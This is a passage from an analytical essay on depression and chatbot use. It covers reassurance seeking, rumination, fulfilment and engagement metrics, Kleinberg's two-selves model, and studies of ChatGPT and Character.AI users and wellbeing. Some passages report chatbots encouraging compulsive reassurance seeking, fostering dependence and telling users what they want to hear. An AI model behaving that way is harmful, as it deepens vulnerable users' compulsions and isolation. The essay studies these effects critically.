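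### Choosing criticism

People often ask assistants to judge their work or behaviour, and depression seems to affect which judgments they want. In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) told participants that two graduate students were each writing a personality profile of them, based on questionnaires they had filled in. Participants only had time to read one profile in full, so they chose from short summaries. In fact everyone saw the same two summaries, one of a happy, self-confident person and the other of someone unhappy and uncomfortable around people. Of the 28 depressed participants, 82% chose the unfavourable profile, compared with 64% of the 25 who had low self-esteem but weren't depressed and 25% of the 20 with high self-esteem.

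Choosing the unfavourable summary need not be self-punishment. The depressed participants rated it as more accurate than the favourable one, by 7.9 to 5.7 on an 11-point scale, and it is reasonable to prefer the report that seems true. If they were mistaken, it was about themselves, and a preference based on a false belief is poor evidence of what would benefit a person.

The psychologist James Coyne had proposed almost the opposite explanation in the 1970s. He argued that depressed people badly want reassurance and ask for it so often that they drive others away, which gives them more of the rejection they feared. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) reviews the wider dispute over whether people with negative views of themselves would rather be praised or have those views confirmed.

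Both motives probably operate in the same person. Giesler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with negative views of themselves were upset by unfavourable feedback and pleased by favourable feedback, but then asked for more of the unfavourable kind. In their own study, participants also ranked five of their qualities by how much they wanted to hear about each. Participants in every group tended to rank their better qualities higher, but only 36% of depressed participants put their best quality first, compared with 58% of those with high self-esteem. Depressed participants wanted feedback about as much as the high self-esteem group did, so they weren't too apathetic to be curious about themselves.

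Suppose a depressed user pastes in a job application and asks for brutal honesty. The assistant lists nine real weaknesses. The user finds the list convincing, gives it a thumbs-up and doesn't apply. If the assistant had praised the application instead, the user might have briefly enjoyed the praise and then discounted it. The user may most need help fixing two of the weaknesses and applying before the deadline, which neither reply provides.

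### Reassurance that doesn't last

Someone worries that a message to a colleague sounded rude and asks an assistant to check. The assistant correctly says it wasn't rude. The worry fades for an hour, then returns, and the person asks again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a person repeats a behaviour because it takes away something unpleasant. Each answer brings relief, so the person keeps asking and never finds out that the worry would have passed without one.

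Most of the evidence about this pattern of reassurance seeking comes from anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), so it may apply only partly to depression. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that chatbots easily become part of the cycle because they are fast, patient and agreeable. In Coyne's account, reassurance seeking damages a depressed person's relationships because friends eventually lose patience. Someone who turns to a chatbot instead avoids that rejection, but also loses one of the few things that might have made them stop.

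Users have noticed the problem themselves. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) analyses online posts by people with OCD. One person found ChatGPT harder to give up than a search engine because it went into the specifics of any question. Another wrote that it had stopped answering their reassurance questions, and a third wrote that it had encouraged their compulsions. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, a clinical case report, describes repeated use beyond what was efficient or convenient, including to seek reassurance.

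*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years, explains how an answer could reassure someone and still leave them wanting to check again. It proposes "closure" as a design aim, meaning that the product helps a person stop checking repeatedly. A product that achieved closure would receive fewer of these requests but fulfill the same share of them. To test for closure, a company would have to follow a user's worry from one episode to the next.

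Auditors can test an assistant for this without waiting for users to come to harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes scripts for simulated users. One plays a person with OCD who tells the chatbot how calming its reassurance is and begins to check in whenever anxiety rises. The auditors look at whether the chatbot becomes part of the ritual or steers the person towards treatment and other people. They need the whole conversation to judge this, since any single comforting reply could be appropriate.

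### Rumination and avoidance

Rumination means dwelling repeatedly on one's negative feelings and their causes, meaning and consequences. *Dyadic examination of rumination and depressive symptoms in Chinese heterogeneous young couples* summarises evidence linking it to negative thinking and anxiety. A ruminating user might ask an assistant why a friendship ended, then how their childhood may have contributed, then what this suggests about their future relationships. Each answer can be thoughtful and well-informed, but the user can end up with a detailed theory of the friendship without having called the friend or decided to let the matter go.

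These questions look much like the ones people ask when they are making progress. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey on emotional support from AI, lists wanting to make sense of a troubling event, memory or thought as one possible reason for using it. Someone who does this once and feels clearer has benefited, but someone who asks about the same event on 30 consecutive nights probably hasn't, even though the 30th question may be worded much like the first.

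Researchers don't yet know how much harm chatbots do by joining in a user's rumination. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reports an association between problematic chatbot use and rumination, but the studies can't show which came first. Research on human conversation gives some reason for concern. *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression* followed young people, many of whose mothers had had major depression, for two years and links going over problems with friends to a risk of depression among them. Those who did this more had more symptoms at the start, but their symptom scores changed no differently from other people's over the two years.

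Avoidance is easier to recognise, because users often say what they are avoiding when they make the request. An assistant can write a polite excuse in seconds, and the user feels relieved at once. The harm comes later, when a friend stops inviting them or an unopened bill is followed by a final demand. People who have lost their motivation but can still enjoy things are especially likely to be harmed, since they may cancel evenings they would have liked. Behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, has patients plan activities and carry them out even when they don't feel like it, whereas users who ask for help with a cancellation are often trying to do the opposite.

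People sometimes avoid pleasant things too. According to PsyPost's *Depressed individuals tend to avoid experiencing positive emotions, study finds* (2024), Yael Millgram and colleagues found that depressed students were more likely than others to distract themselves from pleasant emotions in daily life. But an observer can't treat every cancelled plan as a symptom. An exhausted person may be right to stay at home, and an assistant that argued with every excuse would be annoying and disrespectful.

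### A week with a 95% fulfilment rate

In a hypothetical example, Clara has depression and scores 18 on the PHQ-9 (moderately severe). She sends an assistant 20 requests in one week.

| Purpose | Example | Made | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing time | A quiz about old films | 8 | 8 |
| Wording cancellations | An excuse for missing her sister's birthday lunch | 6 | 6 |
| Reassurance | Whether a text to her manager sounded rude | 4 | 4 |
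| Practical help | Booking a doctor's appointment | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 20 | 19 |

The only request that fails is the doctor's appointment, because the clinic takes bookings only by phone and Clara can't face calling. Her fulfilment rate is 19/20, or 95%. At the end of the week, she scores 18 again on the PHQ-9. It covers the past two weeks, so the two scores cover overlapping periods and a large change would be unlikely. Even so, a user can be this unwell while nearly all her requests are fulfilled.

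The calculation includes only requests that Clara made. Suppose five other things would have helped her, such as finding out whether she qualifies for sick pay or asking her sister to come over, but she didn't ask about them because she didn't think it would make a difference. If the company could count these as unmet needs, the rate would be 19/25, or 76%, but they aren't in the log. Subtracting failed requests from successful ones, as in the desire theorist's balance, gives +18, which looks just as healthy.

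The rate can also move the wrong way. If Clara had given up on practical help, she would have made 18 requests and had 100% of them fulfilled. Suppose instead that she begins to recover. The next week she makes the same 20 requests with the same results, and also tries five harder things, two of which work out. Her rate falls to 21/25, or 84%, even though this is the first week in months that she has tried to change anything.

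A company could give more weight to the doctor's appointment than to the film quiz, but it would need some idea of what matters to Clara, which it can't get from her requests. It would also struggle to detect depression from how she writes. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) matched 187,093 conversations with their users' answers to the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about thoughts of death or self-harm. It warns that predictions from people's language may be too weak to justify using their private histories to screen them.

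### People who do ask for help

Clara's week is possible, but many people with depression use assistants quite differently. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) reports on users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health. Their average PHQ-9 score was almost 16, and only 3% had minimal symptoms. The researchers excluded anyone who wrote fewer than ten messages in the first week, and the median user in the remaining group wrote 80. These people had plenty to say about their problems. They had also sought out a mental health product, which someone who has stopped hoping for help is less likely to do.

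General-purpose chatbots receive such requests too. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) collects online comments from people who asked chatbots for advice about stress and relationships, including one who said it had helped more than expected. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users mention help with job applications and with recognising negative patterns of thought, and one credits chatbots with helping to manage depression and loneliness. Others report no benefit. Such testimony is some evidence that chatbots can help, but it can't show how these people would have fared without one.

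*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot used a single session to bring up a painful belief about the breakup, offer an interpretation that contradicted it, and check whether the person's feelings had shifted. A week later, participants were less distressed than a control group who had only completed the assessments, and a smaller difference may have lasted a month. Distress after a breakup isn't depression, and some of the benefit could have come from having any kind of conversation. The designers chose the steps, though, and if participants had been using a general assistant, some might have asked only for help wording a text to their former partner.

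Practical help could matter most to people who know what they want but can't act on it. In the earlier model, the father missed his son's wedding because his motivation was 3 and the difficulty of going was 4. An assistant that booked the taxi, found a quiet place to sit and told the family he might leave early could perhaps have lowered the difficulty to 2, and he would have gone. The same help would do nothing for a person who no longer wanted to go. For someone like Clara, a doctor's appointment or a completed sick-pay form could help more than the other 18 requests together.

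People who ask AI for help may still use it in an unhealthy way. One short account in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* describes a person on a waiting list for therapy who talks to AI when upsetting memories return and keeps planning to take a break but feels unable to cope without it. The AI may be the best support available to this person, who may also be growing dependent on it. Survey respondents report how important different goals were when they used AI for emotional support, and how often it helped them achieve each one. A company would learn more from these answers than from its fulfilment rate, because they concern what people hoped to get from the conversation.

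### Distress that only a chatbot hears about

Some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case can't establish how the conversations affected her, or whether a different response would have saved her life.

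The RAND survey found that many young people who turn to a chatbot in distress tell nobody about it. The company that runs the chatbot may hold the only written evidence of how badly off some of them are. That evidence is in their messages, and the company will miss it if it counts only whether each message got a suitable reply.

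## What time spent and return visits reveal about a user's interests

A company that can't tell from a user's requests how they are doing might look instead at how much they use the product. People have other things to do, so it seems unlikely that they would keep coming back to something that did them no good. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose to use the product.
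2. They choose what they expect to benefit them.
3. Their expectations are right.
4. So the product benefits the people who use it, and those who use it more benefit more.

Even if all three premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the user is better off with the product than with their next best alternative. Someone whose alternative is lying awake could gain a little from every conversation and still be badly off.

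### Whether people choose what they expect to benefit from

People sometimes use a product because everyone else does. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which social media looked valuable to its users when they considered only their own access, but its value turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off it. Some users would prefer that the platform didn't exist, but stay because they would miss out if they left alone. This probably happens less with assistants, though an employer may expect people to use one.

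*Full-Stack Alignment* points out that preferences inferred from behaviour mix a person's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. For example, someone who puts work before relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or afraid of their boss. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that an AI system can help to create the wants it then satisfies, which makes even willing use weaker evidence of benefit.

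People often do things they don't expect to be good for them. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,933 American adults about their phones. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while about 42% didn't want to change it. Most felt their phone made their life better, but 19% felt it made their life worse.

Expectations can be wrong too. The same people consistently underestimated how much they would use social media in the following weeks. Someone with motivational anhedonia may make a different mistake and spend an evening with a chatbot when they would have enjoyed seeing friends more.

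Still, use is some evidence of benefit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists have also estimated that individual social media platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to American users, beyond anything they pay. But these are estimates of consumer surplus, which is based on how much people would pay for a product or would have to be paid to give it up, so they already depend on people judging well what it is worth to them.

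### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a company that wants to make its users happy can make them worse off by maximising engagement. They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

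Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user looks at posts or videos one at a time. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v*, the value of an average item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- *q*, the span, which is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
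- *p*, the "moreishness", which is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to
- *W*, what the user could have got from doing something else in the time one item takes

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs the user *W*, because they get nothing from it and could have been doing something else. So:

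expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self can predict all this and doesn't visit if the net value would be negative. Here are some invented examples with *W* set to 1.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
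| Harder to stop | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Slower to deliver | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Almost impossible to stop | 3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Making the content interesting for longer doubles both use and value. Making it harder to stop, or slower to deliver, also doubles use but halves the value. A company that records only the length of sessions can't tell these changes apart. In the last row, the user would have to sit through an average of 19 unwanted items to get a benefit of 10, so they don't visit at all. If a company kept making its content more moreish, use would therefore rise and then suddenly stop. This is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who delete their accounts.

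The condition under which more use means less value is easier to see if we rearrange the second equation:

net value = *v*/(1 − *q*) − *W* × (items viewed)

The first term is the total worth of the items the user wanted. More use makes the user worse off whenever this total rises by less than *W* for each extra item viewed. In the rows for content that is harder to stop or slower to deliver, the user views five more items but the total stays at 15, so they lose 5.

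Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that gets the most engagement isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish (better at making users want more) than the most valuable content, or have a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Some moreishness can be worth having, since content that is hard to put down is often enjoyable. Suppose that every rise of 0.1 in *p* also raises *v* by 0.08. Starting from the first row of the table, net value climbs from 10 to 11 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. A company maximising engagement would keep raising *p* until the visit was barely worth making. But if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, engagement is a good guide to users' interests. One way to check is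 to ask users how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they do spend. In the model, the difference is the unwanted part of the session.

For someone with depression, *W* may be the most important quantity. Imagine a man with friends to see and work he likes, so that *W* is 4 per item. The content is worth only 3 per item to him, so he never visits. Depression then takes most of the pleasure out of his friends and his work, and *W* falls to 1. If he still enjoys the content as much as before, he now views five items a session for a net value of 10. The company has gained an engaged user because his life got worse. Each session does help him, as the model implies, given how bad the rest of his day has become.

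He might also be wrong about *W*. Suppose each item is worth 1.5 to him and he thinks the time it takes is worth only 0.5, but he would get 2 from spending that time with a friend. He expects to gain 5 from a session of five items but actually loses 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, so their model doesn't cover this case.

### Experiments with social media users

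The 2020 phone survey was part of an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song first published as *Digital Addiction* (2022). Participants recruited through Facebook ads installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some of them earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

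Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits. 89% used it without being paid to, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone already using the apps exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for a tool that limits their use.

Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that people in the study would use social media 31% less if they had no problems with self-control. The estimated reduction averages 48 minutes a day, but it is less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Someone who spends two hours on an app could therefore have wanted to spend almost all of that time there, or less than half of it.

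Allcott and colleagues emphasise that someone can use an app too much and still get a lot out of it, so overuse doesn't show that the apps were bad for people overall. Cutting down improved an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in the group paid to do so. The group with limits improved by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from better concentration, and neither group changed significantly in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

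A more direct test is to take the product away. If people use a platform because it benefits them, they should feel worse without it. Allcott and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial from the weeks before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

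Those who left Facebook for the longer period improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those who left Instagram improved by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd, less than a quarter of the gain from an average psychological intervention.

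In the trial, about three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps on their phones, as did all the time saved by leaving Instagram. The results therefore mostly compare these two platforms with other uses of a phone, and are less informative about what would happen if people went out instead. The participants were also unusual, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study, and all those who finished had been willing to leave for $25 a week.

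In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who felt worse at the start gained more from leaving Facebook. The later trial, with a sample about 20 times as large, found no significant difference in how much people gained between those who started out feeling better and worse. The two experiments give good reason to doubt that heavy use of social media is a sign that it improves people's mood, but they don't show that heavy use does most people serious harm.

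In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users in 2023 about posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based ranking and posts they would have seen in simple time order. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences would have reduced the anger and hostility, but might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A likely explanation for such results, from *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), is that clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions.

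### How an assistant differs from a feed

People often open a feed to pass the time, so a longer session could mean they got more of what they came for. They usually come to an assistant to get something done, and a good answer ends the visit. Slow delivery is therefore a bigger risk for assistants than for feeds, because a series of answers that fall just short lengthens a session without appealing to the user's impulses.

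Assistants can also make people want to keep using them, for instance by ending every answer with an offer to do something else. The offer may be useful, so it isn't obvious whether to count it against the product. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would choose to have it. This distinction has become important in court. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. But a company can't distinguish addictive features from engaging ones using engagement data alone, because both increase use.

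Return visits seem to be better evidence of a user's interests than time spent, though returning can be a habit. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) similarly assumes that the reflective self chooses whether to engage and the impulsive self determines for how long. If this is right, each return is a considered judgment that the product is worth the time. But over 70% of the people in the 2020 phone survey often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, and they probably did not weigh the decision each morning.

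People may also return because their problem hasn't gone away. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about a problem that is keeping them awake. Version A solves it in one visit for 60 of them, and version B for only 30. Everyone else comes back ten more times that month. Version A gets 100 + 40 × 10 = 500 visits and version B gets 100 + 70 × 10 = 800, so a company that chose the version with more visits would release version B, which helped fewer people. The people who were helped might come back with other questions, but version A would get more visits than version B only if each of them made more than ten extra visits.

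Depression often lasts for months, so someone who has it may return many times. The company could learn something by checking whether people return with new questions or the same one. Even this would not show for certain whether the visits serve a person's interests, because someone with a long illness may be right to keep coming back for support that makes each day a little easier.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about engagement

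OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked." This avoids the mistake of treating long sessions as good ones. But OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This again infers benefit from use, and a user who keeps returning because their worry never goes away would count as a success.

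OpenAI expects its commercial interests to coincide with its users' interests because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more and will subscribe for the long term. This is plausible for someone who uses it for work, but less reassuring for a lonely person who subscribes because nobody else is awake at three in the morning, since they would keep paying whether or not they became less lonely. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes how a person's wish for connection can get lost as it becomes an engagement metric for the system, then daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors.

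In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low value and low moreishness, which helps users most when the surrounding content is hard to stop consuming. OpenAI's reminder had a button to keep chatting, so users could dismiss it at once. Allcott and colleagues think even a short delay could work better if the temptation fades quickly. They randomly assigned some people limits that they could override immediately, and others limits that took two, five or 20 minutes to override or couldn't be overridden at all. They are still studying which works best.

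*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says that Claude should not encourage "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

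Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A user who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. In the two-selves model, Anthropic sides with the reflective self, which seems right for most users. But depression can affect reflection as well as impulse. Someone convinced that they are a burden to their friends might think it over carefully and conclude that they should talk only to Claude. The constitution partly covers this case by also telling Claude to consider a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, but Claude then has to judge when someone's considered view of their own life is mistaken.

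OpenAI describes what it measures, while the constitution describes how a model should act and doesn't say which figures Anthropic uses to decide between versions. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce the behaviour they describe, and say that Anthropic will report shortfalls in places such as its system cards, which it publishes about its models. Anthropic has also published results on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Outsiders can check some of this by having simulated users talk to a model and seeing whether it tries to keep them talking.

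They can't check from such conversations how much weight a company gives to return visits when it chooses what to release, or whether the users who return most are doing well. They would need usage records and the company's experimental results. Allcott and colleagues want social media platforms to share such data with independent researchers, either voluntarily or under a legal requirement. Their 2020 election trial shows that this can work. Meta deactivated the accounts and supplied its internal usage data, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. An AI company could run a similar trial by paying some regular users to stay away for six weeks and asking how they felt.

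## Evidence on chatbot use and wellbeing

Paying people to stay away from a product is expensive, so most researchers who study chatbots compare people who use them a lot with people who use them less. The heavier users are often lonelier or more depressed, and this has three possible explanations. Using a chatbot may make people feel worse, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Distress may lead people to use chatbots, which researchers call reverse causation. Or something else may cause both, as when someone who loses their job has more free time and more reason to be unhappy. More than one of these explanations can be true.

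Reverse causation alone can produce a strong correlation between heavy chatbot use and depression. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are depressed, and 40% of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of the others. Then 80 of the 240 heavy users (33%) are depressed, compared with 120 of the 760 light users (16%), even though the chatbot has harmed nobody. Even if it cured a quarter of the depressed heavy users, 25% of heavy users would still be depressed, and a survey would still find more depression among heavy users than light users.

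### What OpenAI and MIT found about ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One used data from the ChatGPT platform to compare a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. Automatic classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion. Most power users' conversations rarely contained such signs, but for a small number of people, more than half of their conversations did.

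In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups also answered a short survey that popped up in ChatGPT. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset if its voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey didn't ask how people's lives were going, so it can't show whether power users were worse off. OpenAI also followed about 6,000 power users over three months. A few had a growing number of emotional conversations, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in their lives caused the increase.

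The other study was a 28-day trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a voice with a neutral manner or a voice with a more engaging one) and a type of conversation (personal topics, practical tasks or anything the person liked). They did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT beyond the five minutes. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

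In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever group they were in. According to Phang and colleagues, those who spent the most time using the chatbot socialised less by the end of the study and had become more dependent on it.

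Participants chose how long to talk, so all three explanations for the finding about longer use remain possible. A bad month could have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see friends less. A scale of problematic use also probably measures heavy use to some extent, in which case scores would rise with longer use even if the chatbot did no harm.

Phang and colleagues also report results that look more favourable to voice. When they held usage time constant, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This is harder to interpret than a simple comparison of the groups, because voice could itself have affected how long people talked. If voice kept lonely people talking longer but made others stop sooner, then voice and text users who talked for equally long would differ in how lonely they were to begin with, and the benefit of random assignment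 would be lost.

On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks than before, and socialised less. Every participant used a chatbot, so either change might have happened without one. The trial's main outcomes did not include a depression scale. The trial is fairly good evidence that switching between text and voice makes little difference to most people over a month, but it can't show whether an hour a day with ChatGPT is bad for someone who is depressed.

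### Companionship on Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as a fictional hero, a mentor or a romantic partner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it. They measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

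People who used the chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing (coefficient 0.27), but people who used them mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing (−0.48). Each coefficient is the difference in wellbeing associated with a factor when the other measured factors stay the same. A company that looked only at how intensively people used the product would therefore see a good sign and miss the lower wellbeing among those who used it mainly for companionship.

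The researchers also tested whether the link between intensity of use and wellbeing was different for people who mainly wanted companionship. Among everyone else, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.30). Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the coefficient was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, so intensity had almost no association with wellbeing. This difference appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose, not by their descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot or by their chat histories.

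"Intensity" here differs from engagement. Only one of the scale's seven questions is about time spent, while others ask whether people are proud to tell others about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. A generally cheerful, enthusiastic person might score highly on both this scale and the wellbeing questions. The positive association also disappeared in the analysis based on chat histories that 237 participants shared.

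Zhang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the lower wellbeing of people who seek companionship from chatbots. These people may get used to turning to chatbots instead of people, or people whose wellbeing is already low may be more likely to want a chatbot's company. People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship. If chatbots made up for having few friends and relatives, a small social circle should have mattered less to the wellbeing of people who used chatbots for companionship, but the researchers found no sign of this.

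A single survey can't separate these explanations, so many of the same researchers ran a study with a follow-up. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who used them intensively at follow-up had lower wellbeing. The researchers conclude that sustained use is associated with lower wellbeing, mostly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

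The evidence for this order of events is weaker than it sounds. Once the researchers took later use into account, intensive use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later (−0.03, not significant). The indirect association through later use was also only −0.03, though it was statistically significant. The researchers also measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they couldn't tell which of these changed first. Someone whose marriage ended in month eight could be lonely, miserable and talking to a chatbot by month 12 without the chatbot having caused any of it.

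Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out. Most had left the website the researchers recruited from, but heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they could not adjust for what happened to people after the first survey. For example, someone who felt much better and stopped using chatbots might well have ignored an invitation to a study about them.

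### Daily use and the purposes people have for it

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (*JAMA Network Open*, January 2026) found higher odds of depression among daily users. Roy Perlis and colleagues gave the PHQ-9 to 20,847 adults in the spring of 2025. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, about a sixth of a standard deviation. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users, so symptoms didn't rise steadily with use.

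Without adjustment, 32% of people who used AI at least daily reached the screening threshold of 10, compared with 26% of everyone else. Most daily users were therefore below the threshold, and AI use would be a very poor way to identify people with depression. The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64 and was not significant among those under 25 or over 64. Social media use did not explain the association.

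When the researchers separated AI use by purpose, only personal use was associated with more symptoms, not use for work or school. Reverse causation would predict this difference, since people often use AI at work because their job requires it, however they feel, but are free to turn to it at home when they are low. We would also expect the difference if personal use replaced time with friends and work use didn't. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit equally well with AI use causing symptoms, symptoms causing AI use, or neither.

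*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, also found that the purpose of generative AI use mattered more than its frequency. Frequency had almost no association with depressive symptoms (−0.016). Searching for information (−0.089) and translation were associated with slightly fewer symptoms. Chatting or companionship was associated with slightly more (0.039), but so were help with writing (0.060) and programming (0.057). Adding all eight purposes to the analysis increased the explained variation in symptoms from 3.8% to 5.9%, so a company that knew what every student used AI for would still know very little about which of them were depressed.

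Debugging code seems unlikely to be worse for students than seeking companionship from a chatbot. A third cause seems more likely, since students who ask for help with essays and code may be the ones with deadlines. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and similarly found that programming was the use of ChatGPT linked to falling wellbeing over time, and that loneliness didn't explain the link.

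The Japanese study also shows that results can change when researchers follow people over time. At a single point, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and had lower wellbeing as a result. Over the six months, the researchers did not find that use led to lower wellbeing through loneliness. They suggest the effects may be short-lived. Another possibility is that lonely people ask more questions and that asking them does no lasting harm.

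### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

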